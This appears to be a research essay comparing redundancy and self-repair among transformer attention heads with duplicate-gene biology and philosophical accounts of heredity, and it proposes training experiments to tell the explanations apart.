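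*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) estimates that in a simplified model with H heads and F hidden features in the data, pruning could remove about H − F heads without much loss, leaving one per feature. The result applies to versions of attention that reduce the attention scores of irrelevant heads. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so the formula can't yet predict how many of its heads could be removed.

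### Gene fates without a common ancestor

The early induction heads in Pythia 1B that became attention sinks look most like lost duplicate genes. They stopped performing induction while other heads continued to, and ablating them at the end of training did no harm. The change also seems permanent, like the loss of a gene, since no head in Xu's three models stopped being a sink once it had become one. But only three of Pythia's 63 final sinks came from the early induction circuit, so most sinks did not start as redundant induction heads.

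In a small German–English model, Michel's team found another pattern that resembles gene loss. After one or two passes through the training data, removing each additional head did about the same damage, as if the heads were equally important. From the tenth pass onward, the team could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the BLEU score. Similarly, a genome with many new duplicates would contain more and more dispensable copies as mutations disabled them. But the early heads may have been equally important only because none had learned much yet.

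Head 6.1 in OLMoE is the best candidate for a divided function, but it does not fit the model of Force and colleagues, in which each duplicate starts with both functions and loses one. The head began by completing repeated pairs, which other heads continued to do. It later became specialised in finding earlier occurrences, which head 3.15 had done throughout the observed training. Head 6.1 therefore moved from one shared role to another instead of dividing two roles with a copy of itself.

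In OLMo-7B, the number of general heads increased from 94 to 233 while specialised heads were appearing, and many of the specialised heads had previously been inactive. General heads dividing their work among specialists therefore does not seem to fully explain the change. In Pythia 1B's agreement circuit, the opposite of division happened, as work that two heads had mostly shared ended up mainly in a third.

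The model of Force and colleagues fails most clearly for this third head, head 13.7, because in that model neither copy can gain a function. Head 13.7 contributed almost nothing to agreement at step 2,000 but later became the main head for it. Duplicate genes do gain new functions, but only through rare beneficial mutations. Each training step, by contrast, can adjust every head to reduce the same error, so a head can acquire a function that others already perform.

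The formula for the probability of subfunctionalisation also cannot apply to these heads, because they never started as two copies with the same functions. Counting them as duplicates from the moment they first behave alike would assume the common origin that the test was meant to detect.

A shared training history can still affect how well parts of a network work together. Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer of a network to weights from a trained one and trained only the second. The network learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization than when the first layer came from a different one, even though every first layer had supported the task in its original network. This is probably because each network stores the same information in different directions of the residual stream. Two heads in one model can therefore work with the same surrounding parts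 because they developed in the same network, even though neither descends from the other.

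## Why redundancy exists and what maintains it

A shared training history may explain why two heads can work with the same surrounding parts, but it doesn't explain why a spare head keeps the ability to do a job that another head already does. Geneticists face the same problem with duplicate genes, because natural selection can't remove harmless mutations that disable an unneeded copy.

Duplicate genes in a nematode worm can nevertheless stay redundant for more than 80 million years, according to *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 11% of the pairs tested, suppressing both genes at once harmed the worm more than their separate effects could explain.

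### When selection can keep a duplicate

Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, review the conditions under which a spare gene can survive, many of them from a 1997 model by Nowak, Boerlijst and colleagues. Two identical genes, A and B, with a single function don't meet these conditions. B helps only the offspring in which A has just mutated, and mutations also destroy B. Selection could keep both only if each gene mutated less often than the other, which is impossible. If B mutates more often, selection eliminates it, and if the rates are equal, chance eventually silences one of the two.

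The outcome changes if genes can also fail without mutating, through an error during development. Let u be a gene's mutation rate and δ the probability that its product fails in an individual whose gene is intact. B is then useful whenever A's product fails, and selection keeps both genes if

u(B) < δ(A) and u(A) < δ(B).

Suppose u is one in a million and δ is one in 10,000 for both genes. Only about one individual in 10,000 needs B as a spare, so individuals without B have a disadvantage of about one in 10,000. Mutation produces such individuals at a rate of one in a million. The two processes balance when about 0.000001/0.0001, or 1%, of the population lacks B.

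A third copy would help only when both of the others failed, which happens once in 100 million cases. Mutations would destroy it far more often than that, so it would disappear. In general, selection can keep n copies if

n < 1 + ln u / ln δ,

which is 2.5 in this example, enough for two copies.

A spare gene can also survive because it has a job of its own. Suppose gene B has its own job but can also do gene A's, though less well. Selection keeps A because it does its job better than B does, and keeps B for B's own job. The overlap lasts if mutations disable A more often than they remove B's ability to do A's job. Krakauer and Nowak conclude that almost every model of lasting redundancy needs some inequality of this kind between the two genes.

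### Selection for robustness itself

Populations can also become more robust to mutation without any genotype reproducing faster than another. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen consider a set of equally fit genotypes and connect any two that differ by a single mutation.

In a hypothetical row of three genotypes, P–Q–R, mutations between neighbors are harmless and all others are fatal. Q has two possible harmless mutations, while P and R have one each. If the population were spread evenly, the average number of possible harmless mutations per individual would be 4/3, or 1.33. But Q's offspring survive mutation more often, so Q becomes more common. The population settles in the proportions 1 : √2 : 1, where Q makes up 41% of the population and the average rises to 1.41.

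This effect requires a steady supply of mutants. If M is the population size and μ the mutation rate per individual, the effect vanishes when Mμ is far below 1, because the population then consists of one genotype at a time and drifts among genotypes, spending equal time on each. Van Nimwegen's team simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, each with 54 possible single mutations. On average, 12.0 of these mutations were harmless across all the connected sequences that folded correctly, compared with 15.7 in large evolving populations. The increase levelled off only when Mμ reached about 500, which would take 500 million individuals at a mutation rate of one in a million.

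*Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) supports the theory with laboratory evolution of an enzyme. The researchers estimated from the results that about 51% of single-letter mutations would be harmless in a large population, more than the average over all working versions of the gene.

A similar limit applies to gene duplicates. Krakauer and Nowak describe a model by Andreas Wagner in which redundancy can increase only if the effective population size times the mutation rate exceeds 1, and increases reasonably quickly only if the product is much larger. Wagner's *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection* (1997) adds that selection can substantially slow the decay of redundancy even in small populations. Still, Dandage and Landry judge that protection against mutation is normally too weak an advantage to preserve paralogs by itself.

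### Why training should neglect a silent backup

Gradient descent has a comparable difficulty, because it changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Suppose a head puts attention a on "Mary", reads the vector v there, and uses the matrix W to determine what it writes. It writes aWv into the residual stream. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, then

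gradient for W = a g vᵀ,

where g vᵀ is the table of products of the entries of g and v. A backup that ignores "Mary" while the name movers work has a = 0, so these sentences give its copying weights no training signal. The perfectly dormant backup described by Gong and colleagues gets none either, because g is zero.

Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient keeps 99.997% of its value per step, but only about 5% after 100,000 steps.

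Without weight decay, an unused W would stay as it was. The randomness of training doesn't scramble it the way random mutations scramble an unused gene, because the gradient for W is zero on every text where W is unused. But the rest of the network keeps changing, so W may no longer fit the signals that reach it.

This argument doesn't fully apply to the known backup heads, because they aren't silent. Head 10.6 gives the right name about half as much attention as the name movers do, so its copying weights should receive about half as strong a signal, other things being equal.

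Redundancy is even easier to explain when heads add to one another's contributions. When a model chooses between two names, raising the correct name's logit margin from 2 to 4 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, so training can still favor an extra head after the model gets the answer right. Krakauer and Nowak make the same point about genes, arguing that selection for extra copies is easy to explain when more of the product is better.

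Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads copy names on more general text, which would also maintain the heads' ability to copy names in the Mary and John sentences. If a head is the main copier on even one text in a thousand, those texts keep training its copying weights. The head then resembles gene B with a function of its own. This seems to be the best explanation for the backups in GPT-2 small, although Rushing and Nanda didn't measure how much of the heads' training signal comes from such texts.

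### Three explanations for robustness

*Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* divides explanations of robustness to gene loss into three groups. Selection may favour robustness directly, robustness may be a side effect of selection for coping with a changing environment, or it may be a by-product of how complex networks work. According to the paper, a combination is more likely than any one alone.

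The same division applies to self-repair. Training might directly reward a model for still working after it loses components. It might instead reward handling varied or damaged text, with robustness to ablation as a side effect. Or self-repair might come from features of the model that exist for unrelated reasons.

In genetics, there is good evidence that robustness to mutations can be a side effect of selection for robustness to the environment. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* used deletions of nearly all of yeast's nonessential genes. Deletions that made the yeast more sensitive to other mutations also tended to make it more sensitive to environmental change and random variation. Selection for withstanding a harsh environment is also easier to explain than selection for withstanding mutations, because the benefit is immediate.

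Russo, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Simple biological controllers drive the evolution of soft modes*, found a similar pattern in data on about 5,000 yeast strains. They counted a gene as a buffer if deleting it made another deletion or a stressful environment more harmful than expected. Genes that buffered against six or seven of 14 environments were much more likely to buffer against at least 300 other deletions than genes that buffered against only one or two environments.

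Russo and colleagues propose that cells condense many kinds of stress into a few internal signals. If mutations and environmental stresses tend to disturb the cell in the same direction, a control system that evolved to correct one will also correct the other. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* describes an experiment that provides some support. A bacterial virus evolved under fluctuating temperatures, and the more heat-tolerant viruses also withstood random mutations better.

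The evidence is mixed. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* used computer models of metabolism in hundreds of bacterial strains to test whether strains that can live on more carbon sources also tolerate gene loss better, and found no such link. However, the ability to use many carbon sources is different from the ability to withstand a disturbance while living on one of them.

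The other explanations also have support. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* uses data on gene activity to argue that selection directly favoured robustness. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* sets out the view that robustness is a by-product. On this view, most proteins in a typical network have few connections, so losing one may do little harm even if selection never favoured robustness.

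### Dropout, deliberate and natural

Dropout is the clearest way for training to reward robustness directly. If training disables a name mover on 10% of steps, a backup can affect the answer on those steps, so it receives a gradient. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout produced the backups in GPT-2 small, which was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2.

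Ordinary dropout removes scattered activations rather than whole heads, but two other methods remove whole heads during training. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) reports that this made a translation model less dependent on a few dominant heads and easier to prune. *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (2020) reports that in speech recognition, heads that were redundant in the ordinary model learned useful patterns. In both cases, training spread the work among more heads. This isn't direct evidence of self-repair, because heads that all contribute from the start needn't respond when one is removed.

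Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT and Pythia models with different dropout rates and found that those trained without dropout performed better. A method that edits weights also replaced facts more successfully in the BERT models trained without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes editing harder. A method that edits activations showed no notable difference, so the evidence for multiple copies is only indirect.

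Dropout may even weaken one kind of compensation, in which neighbouring layers oppose each other. Patrawala and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason why this opposition isn't consistent in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. With only two such families, other differences are hard to rule out.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that something like dropout might occur naturally in a model trained without it. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, a network that can work without that component would lose less performance during training. However, gradient descent does not select from a population of networks, and it can't reinforce an ability that doesn't yet affect the loss. A backup would be reinforced only on steps when the main component was failing.

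Heads lose their roles during training, but in Pythia 1B's agreement circuit one main head gradually replaced another, which doesn't look like a sudden breakdown. For natural dropout to maintain backup heads, heads would have to fail often enough to outweigh the decay of unused weights, and there is no good evidence yet that they do.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also handle corrupted inputs even when they were trained only on intact ones. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs to continue intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then corrupted some of the numbers in new sequences and tested whether the models still gave the right continuation. Accuracy stayed at or above 50% until they had corrupted about 40% of the positions.

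Redundancy in the inputs probably explains some of this robustness. In a sequence with a constant step, any two remaining numbers and their positions determine the rest. Heads that read different parts of an intact sequence can all help predict the answer, so training would tend to maintain several routes to it as a side effect of learning from redundant data.

Garg and Beck also ablated at least half of the eight heads in a single layer of a ten-layer model, and in some cases all eight. Accuracy on corrupted inputs stayed close to its level without ablation. But they averaged the accuracy over the layers, which could hide a large loss in one of them. The result also doesn't show that later heads changed their contributions.

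Further training on sequences with half the positions corrupted raised the corruption the model could tolerate from 40% to 90%, while accuracy on intact sequences barely changed (99.7%, compared with 99.9%). Training with 90% corruption lowered accuracy on intact sequences to 60%. Training can therefore easily increase robustness to bad inputs, but Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted text and recovery from ablation as distinct problems. These results would support the side-effect explanation only if the same extra training also increased self-repair.

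### Repair as a by-product

Normalisation needs nothing to maintain it, because the rescaling is part of the model's design and can't fade from disuse. Rushing and Nanda regard the repair it produces as a side effect, and warn that other apparent repair may also come from putting the model into states it never normally enters.

Counterweights must be maintained, and training can do this because they affect the intact model's output. One possible benefit is calibration, which means matching the model's confidence to how often it is right. Suppose earlier components give one of two names a probability of 95%, but that name is right only 80% of the time. The average loss is 0.64. A counterweight that lowers the name's margin by 1.56 brings its probability down to 80% and the average loss down to 0.50. Ablating the counterweight would raise the right name's margin in most sentences but also raise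 the average loss.

Training does seem to maintain the opposition between neighbouring layers. Patrawala's team found no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's training, but it had appeared by 21% and grew stronger afterward, despite weight decay. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was especially common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. This suggests that the opposition is useful in the intact model, though perhaps not for calibration.

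Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis as the reason later heads take over. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough prediction of the next token, and many components reduce its remaining error. Name movers and backups may respond to the same cue, which would fit this view if the first head to respond also writes a signal marking the task as done.

Rushing and Nanda tested part of this by adding a head's output back into its own input. The contribution of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium then fell in proportion to the amount they added, as expected if its output includes a signal that the job is done. But some heads contributed more, and others showed a mixture of the two responses.

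The hypothesis also fits poorly with tasks that need several steps in a fixed order. For example, a model can't easily repeat the name circuit's whole sequence of steps in later layers. Even where the hypothesis holds, it explains only how a later head can take over. Training still has to maintain that head, which requires texts where earlier heads do only part of the work.

Random noise in training may also favour redundancy. A common idea is that noise pushes a network towards flat minima, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. This is the closest parallel to van Nimwegen's model, in which mutation itself shifts a population towards robust genotypes. If one head supplies a margin of 2 and its output varies by 10%, the margin varies by 0.2, but if two heads supply half each and vary independently by 10%, the margin typically varies by only 0.14.

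Such noise would favor sharing work among heads, but not keeping an inactive spare. Small changes in weights are also much milder than losing a head. Noise can even remove spare parts, since Chen and colleagues found that it can make neurons' weights more alike or push them towards zero.

### Training experiments that could separate the explanations

These explanations make different predictions about how self-repair should change with training.

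| Change to training | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, ordinary dropout or whole-head dropout | Direct reward for surviving a loss | Backups respond more strongly when training disables whole heads |
| Brief failures of random heads, at several rates | Natural dropout | Repair grows at failure rates that also occur in ordinary training |
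| Further training on corrupted text | Side effect of coping with bad inputs | Ablation on clean text produces more repair |
| No texts on which the backups do most of the copying | Use on other inputs | The backups lose their ability to copy names |
| Further training with the counterweights disabled | A use for opposition in the intact model | Other components rebuild the opposition |
| Different learning rates and batch sizes | Gradient noise | More noise produces more repair at the same loss |

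Researchers could begin the dropout comparison with the models that Liu and colleagues released. They would need to compare heads with similar direct effects, because dropout may also change those effects in the intact model. They should also measure backups, counterweights and normalisation separately, since dropout could strengthen one and weaken another. Several training runs per setting would help distinguish these effects from chance.

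The most direct test of what maintains backup heads would be to remove from a model's training data the texts on which they do the copying. A control model would lose the same amount of randomly chosen text, and both would be trained with and without weight decay. If the backups lose the ability to copy only with weight decay, their unused weights are probably shrinking. If they lose it either way, changes elsewhere in the network are a likelier cause. If they keep it in every version, training on the sentences where they seem to be spares may be enough to maintain them.

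## Whether persistence of function without copying is heredity

When a trait outlasts the organisms that carry it, the reason is usually inheritance. A function in a neural network can also outlast the attention head that performs it, either because a backup head takes over after an ablation or because training moves the function to another head. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether this kind of persistence counts as heredity. On the strict view, heredity requires one thing to come from another, through copying or shared material. On the permissive view, selection can act on a pattern that merely lasts or recurs, even if its carriers change.

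### What makes something a copy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced "replicator" as a more general term than "gene". Godfrey-Smith (2000) quotes Dawkins's definition of a replicator in *The Replicator in Retrospect* as "anything of which copies are made". The philosopher David Hull defined a replicator as something that passes on its structure largely intact. Hull's definition can include a whole bacterium that divides in two, whereas Dawkins counted only its genome.

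Neither definition explains what copying is. Godfrey-Smith proposes that Y is a replicate of X if two conditions hold:

- X and Y are similar in some relevant respect.
- X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity.

A photocopied page meets both conditions. The original can't copy itself, but given the machine, its words explain the words on the copy. The genes involved in making thumbs meet the second condition, but thumbs themselves don't. Although a child's thumb resembles a parent's, a parent who loses a thumb still has children with ordinary thumbs.

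The definition applies to particular features. A photocopier transmits the words on a page but not the thickness of the paper. Anyone who claims that one attention head inherited something from another should therefore specify which feature was inherited, such as where the head attends or the direction in which it writes.

Heredity doesn't always require replicators. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith says that a correlation between parents and offspring is enough for the third condition. A child isn't a replicate of either parent, since neither parent is responsible for the overall resemblance, but heredity still links them. We still have to be able to identify parents and offspring to apply this weaker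 requirement.

### Whether matter has to pass from parent to offspring

Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, bases descent on shared material instead of similarity. A photocopy of a painting looks more like the whole painting than half of the torn canvas does, but only the torn half is physically part of the original. Biological reproduction resembles tearing the canvas because some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent.

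The torn canvas still doesn't reproduce, because the half can't produce further paintings. A reproducer, in Griesemer's sense, passes on organised parts that let its offspring develop, that is, acquire the capacity to reproduce. The offspring need not otherwise resemble the parent closely.

Griesemer also separates heredity from inheritance. Heredity is a relation between parents and offspring, measured by how strongly they correlate. Inheritance, which requires shared material, is one kind of process that produces this relation, but there are others. The Sun persists through many generations, and each generation of turtles builds a nest from beach sand, so offspring have sunlight and sand available, as their parents did. Persistence can therefore contribute to heredity in this weak sense without inheritance.

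Viruses are a problem for the requirement that parent and offspring share material. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith discusses retroviruses such as HIV, which carry their genes as RNA. An infected cell copies the viral sequence into its own DNA and later produces new viral RNA and a new coat. The new virus contains no material from the old one, except by accidental recycling. Yet retroviruses pass on small variations and clearly evolve. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the offspring's form without supplying its matter.

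Prions are a more doubtful case. A prion is a misfolded protein that causes other proteins with the same sequence to misfold. It determines their shape, but the cell had already made them, so Godfrey-Smith thinks the process may be closer to transformation than reproduction. Prions are probably the nearest biological counterpart to one head shaping another. Ordinary training doesn't change the number of heads in a model, so a head can influence existing heads but can't produce a new one.

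### Selection through persistence

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard starts from cases where reproduction is hard to identify. In *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction*, Bouchard argues that models of variation and persistence can accommodate ecosystems, which don't fully fit conventional models of reproducing populations.

Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that grows from one root system, shows how this might work. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) applies Bouchard's reasoning to the grove's shape and density. New trees sprout within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, and trees in good soil tend to last longer. The grove gradually comes to fit its ground, although it never produces a second grove.

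Other patterns last even though all their parts change. The modern nitrogen cycle is about 2.7 billion years old, but the species that perform its steps have changed. Ford Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen call their theory of such patterns "It's the song, not the singer". In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), Doolittle argues that a process can favor organisms that perform it. Organisms can live by performing steps of the nitrogen cycle, so the cycle's existence encourages the evolution of organisms that keep it going.

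Doolittle suggests two changes to Lewontin's conditions. Differences in persistence would count alongside differences in reproduction, and a thing's resemblance to itself over time would replace resemblance between parent and offspring. In *Survival of the Systems*, Lenton, Kohler and colleagues also hold that selection can act through persistence alone.

This view fits some of the evidence from training surprisingly well. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's procedure for completing names stayed much the same while different heads came to perform it. Recruitment is also plausible, because once later layers can use a signal that marks a repeated name, strengthening any earlier head that sends it will tend to lower the loss. The later layers would then favour new heads that send the signal, much as the nitrogen cycle favours microbes that can perform one of its steps.

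Defenders of the permissive view can also answer the objection that complex adaptations can't accumulate without reproduction. Arthur considers a lock with 23 letter wheels and one correct combination. Finding it by trying random combinations at one per second would take around 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to be solved one at a time. Keeping the correct letters saves the time, and this doesn't require copying the lock.

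Function, the purpose of a trait, is easy to confuse with heredity. Bourrat (2021) quotes Justin Garson's proposal that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Suppose training preserves a head's copying weights because copying names lowers the loss, while other heads lose theirs. If the model's heads count as a population, copying names is then the head's function in Garson's sense. It would still be the head's function if no other head had ever influenced it, so one can accept Garson's theory without claiming that the head inherited anything.

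### Objections to persistence as heredity

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, accept that persistence alone can produce a weak form of selection, because a group's composition changes if some members last longer than others. But a group that only loses members eventually disappears, usually long before it could evolve anything as complex as an eye. They add that Bouchard's account needs something like reproduction to explain where new traits come from.

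Doolittle answers that a persisting entity often contains smaller units that do reproduce. A clade (an ancestor and all its descendants) has no offspring clades in this framework, but its organisms reproduce and keep supplying new variation. Neural networks have no such reproducing units, but their weights keep changing, so Arthur's lock is a better model of how they could accumulate improvements.

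Zhang and Li also discuss a thought experiment by Mathieu Charbonneau. A researcher synthesises bacteria that can't reproduce, exposes them to a poison, and records in a spreadsheet how many of each type survive. The researcher then synthesises a new batch in the same proportions as the survivors and repeats the procedure. The most resistant type comes to dominate, although no bacterium has a parent. Charbonneau argues that selection needs new members to renew the population and "memory", the retention of changes in the population's composition, and that neither requires parents.

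Zhang and Li reply that the new bacteria did not evolve from the old ones, and that the researcher does almost all the work. They compare the bacteria to a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by other people underwater. The comparison seems to apply to attention heads too, because an outside training procedure makes all the changes to their weights. But a photocopier also does nearly all the work of making a photocopy, and the result is still a copy. It matters more whether the earlier version determines what the outside process produces.

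Charbonneau's spreadsheet depends on the earlier bacteria, since different survivors would lead to a different batch. Ordinary training text holds no comparable record of a network's heads. A new network trained from random weights on the same text may learn to copy names as the old one did, but it would do so whatever the old network's heads had been like. The function would then return without even the kind of memory that Charbonneau requires. Training the new network on the old one's outputs would be closer to the spreadsheet, because those outputs carry information about the old network.

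Another difficulty is that a function may have too many sources. Doolittle quotes Godfrey-Smith's warning that "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all". An ecosystem may draw its organisms from many earlier ecosystems, so it need not resemble any one of them. In a network, the gradient that changes one head depends on the later layers and on what the other heads already contribute. Choosing one earlier head as the parent could therefore be arbitrary.

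Doolittle's solution is to look for each trait's parents separately. The same approach could work for attention heads. The direction in which a head writes may depend mainly on one predecessor, even if the rest of its behaviour has many sources.

### A counterfactual test

Godfrey-Smith's second condition suggests a test. Suppose head A performs a function early in training and head B performs it later. If A had performed it differently, would B differ in the same way?

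The test requires at least two ways of doing the same job. In the name circuit, a head can tell later heads to ignore "John" either by signalling where the name first occurred or by signalling the name itself. GPT-2 small relies more on position. An experimenter could train A to use one signal or the other and then see which one B uses. A simple measure of transmission is

T = P(B uses position, if A uses position) − P(B uses position, if A uses the name).

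If B always uses the same signal as A, T is 1. If A's choice makes no difference, T is 0. A negative value means B tends to use the signal that A doesn't, which would show dependence without inheritance of A's method. Zhang and Li discuss a similar case in fish that release steroids that influence the sex of the next generation, and the sex ratios of successive generations are negatively correlated.

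The main alternative explanation to copying is a common cause. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar body shapes independently because the same shape suits fast swimming. This is convergent evolution, and attention heads can converge for a similar reason. They are trained on the same text with the same loss function, and they often receive the same input. If copying a name lowers the loss, several heads may learn to do it independently.

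Singh and colleagues showed experimentally that convergence alone can make heads resemble each other. Each second-layer head in their small network could learn the task with the others disabled throughout training, so it can't have copied its solution from them. Resemblance between two heads is therefore poor evidence that one shaped the other.

Singh's team also suspected that Head 3 helped Head 1 learn sooner in the full network. That would affect when Head 1 learned the task, but not necessarily how Head 1 performs it. If Head 1 would have reached the same solution later without that help, it didn't inherit the solution from Head 3.

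The result of the test depends on when the change is made. A change to the ancestral gene of BDF1 and BDF2 before the duplication would have appeared in both copies. A new mutation in BDF1 doesn't normally change BDF2, so changing one of them today would suggest that neither inherited anything from the other. Paralogs and heads both have a common cause, but for paralogs it was a gene that the cell copied, while for heads it is the training text and the loss, neither of which is a head.

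### Backup heads, moving functions, cloned layers and duplicated genes

The table applies the criteria to four cases. In the first two rows, the source is the head that originally performed the function. In the last two, it is the layer or gene before copying.

| Case | Does it resemble the source? | Did the source cause the resemblance? | Did material pass from the source? | Does the function persist? |
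|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head in a fixed network | Partly | No evidence that it did | No | Mostly |
| Function that moves between heads in training | In what it does | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Cloned layer | Exactly at first | Yes | No | Usually |
| Duplicated gene | Almost exactly at first | Yes | Depends on how the duplication happened | Usually |

The function largely survives in every case, so persistence can't tell us whether one part inherited anything from another.

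When an experimenter disables the name movers in a trained network, head 10.2 copies "Mary" more strongly, but its weights stay the same, so it does not acquire its backup ability at that point. The name movers might have influenced those weights during training, but no experiment on the finished model can settle whether they did.

Functions that move between heads during training are more promising examples of heredity, but the best-documented case isn't ideal. In Pythia 1B, subject-verb agreement moved mainly from head 15.7 to head 13.7. Head 15.7 is in the last layer, so only the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits come after it. That matrix largely determines which direction favours "are" over "is", and head 13.7 could have learned the direction from it without 15.7. Transmission seems more likely between heads earlier in the model, whose outputs later layers have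 learned to use.

A head passes the counterfactual test when compared with itself later in training. Each training step changes a weight only slightly, so a small difference at one step usually remains at the next. Doolittle would replace heritability with this kind of persistence. But only one head is involved, so it's more natural to say that the head has lasted than that it has inherited its weights.

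A cloned layer easily meets Godfrey-Smith's definition. If a weight had been 0.1 higher before the copying, the corresponding weight in the new layer would also have been 0.1 higher. If a developer clones a neuron and splits its outgoing weight equally, each copy receives half of any difference in that weight. Further training can make the copies less alike, but they still have a common origin.

A cloned layer isn't a reproducer in Griesemer's sense. The computer writes the same numbers to another place in memory, so the new layer contains no material from the old one. The new layer also doesn't develop the ability to produce more layers.

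A duplicated gene is the clearest replicator of the four, but it meets the material criterion only in some cases. In ordinary DNA replication, each new double strand keeps one of the two old strands. But Godfrey-Smith describes a kind of "jumping gene" that can also multiply through an RNA intermediate, in which case the new copy gets its sequence from the old one but none of its material. Griesemer wouldn't call a gene on its own a reproducer in any case, because it is only one part of the machinery that lets an organism develop.

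### From persistence to selection among heads

Even if persistence can take the place of reproduction, it doesn't follow that training selects among heads. Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection: an entity's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and variation is slow enough not to destroy earlier progress. Arthur argues that a network under gradient descent meets all three. Random batches of data vary the weights, weights near an optimum change more slowly because their gradients are smaller, and a low learning rate keeps each change small.

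Random variation is the hardest condition to accept. Batches are random, but the gradient is calculated to reduce the error on each batch, so its updates are directed, not random. Arthur is reluctant to call cumulative selection "learning" because people don't learn French by speaking random gibberish until someone answers. Gradient descent doesn't search by random trial either.

Arthur's argument also treats the whole network as the entity and its weights as the features. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that heads compete with one another, because the three requirements would have to hold for the heads themselves.

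Heads vary because they begin with different random weights and keep changing. But selection needs a continuing supply of new variants to build anything complex, and pruning a finished model without further training only removes heads from a fixed set. Arthur compares this kind of process to a series of sieves, which sort beads by size but can't produce a bead that wasn't there at the start.

Heads also differ in how long they keep a role. Xu found that some early induction heads in Pythia 1B became attention sinks while other heads continued to perform induction. This would be selection only if the heads that kept the role did so because of how they performed induction. Their position in the network, a chance event in training, or a new use for the heads that changed roles could also explain the difference. Repeated training runs that change only a head's method could distinguish these explanations.

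The remaining requirement is that a successful head's method is passed on. The method can persist in the same head without being copied because the weights change slowly. The lock search would fail without similar persistence. If each correct wheel had a 50% chance of spinning again at each turn, fewer than two of the 23 letters would be right on average, however long the search went on.

A method that lasts within one head doesn't spread to others. If that head changes roles and its successor has to learn the job from the data alone, any improvement specific to the old head is lost. Gradient descent can still improve each head separately, which seems enough to explain how heads become good at their jobs. Selection among heads would add to this explanation only if one head's method affected its successors.

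### How one head's solution could shape another's

Researchers could test this in a small transformer trained to complete names. They would control how one head marks the repeated name, then make another head take over.

1. Keep all but one of the heads that could mark the repeated name disabled, with their starting weights unchanged. Train the remaining head, A, to do the job. In half of the runs, add a temporary training objective that makes A signal the name's position. In the other half, make it signal the name itself.
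2. Continue until both versions are equally accurate, and remove the extra objective.
3. Enable the other heads and gradually reduce A's output to zero while training continues.
4. When another head, B, has taken over, substitute outputs from altered sentences to find out which signal B uses.

Each pair of runs should have the same starting weights and see the same data in the same order, so that only A's method differs at the start. If B uses position in 30 of the 40 runs where A used position, but in only 12 of the 40 where A used the name, then T is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. The data and loss were the same in both groups of runs, so they can't explain this difference.

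To learn how the influence reaches B, the researchers could do further runs in which they remove A completely before enabling any other head. If B still tended to use A's signal, the rest of the network must have kept some trace of A's method, probably in later layers that had learned to read that signal. Resetting those layers to their starting weights should then remove most of the effect.

Inheritance through later layers would be indirect, but Godfrey-Smith allows for indirect copying. When a young bird learns a song from an adult, the pattern passes from one brain to another as sound. In the network, the pattern would pass from A to the later layers and from them to B. A would have shaped one feature of B, which already existed, much as a prion changes the shape of an existing protein.

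Two possible signals would also allow very little to evolve. Godfrey-Smith reports that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish replicators with a few possible forms from those with indefinitely many, and consider the second kind necessary for continuing evolution. To test for a wider range, the researchers could train A to write its signal in a different random direction in each run, and then check whether B's direction was closer to A's in the same run than to A's in other runs with the same starting weights.

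The effect would also have to survive repeated takeovers. If B passes its method to a third head as reliably as A passed it to B, T from A to the third head is 0.45², or about 0.20. After five takeovers it is 0.45⁵, or less than 0.02, so almost nothing of A's method remains. If T were 0.95 for each takeover, it would still be about 0.77 after five. A single positive result could therefore show that one head had inherited something from another, even if the link were far too weak for selection to build on.

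## Removing unwanted structure when other parts can replace it

A developer who wants to rid a model of a function, such as a dangerous skill or a habit of flattering users, may remove the parts that seem to carry it and find that the function remains or comes back. Knowing why this happens is much more useful to the developer than knowing whether one attention head inherited the function from another.

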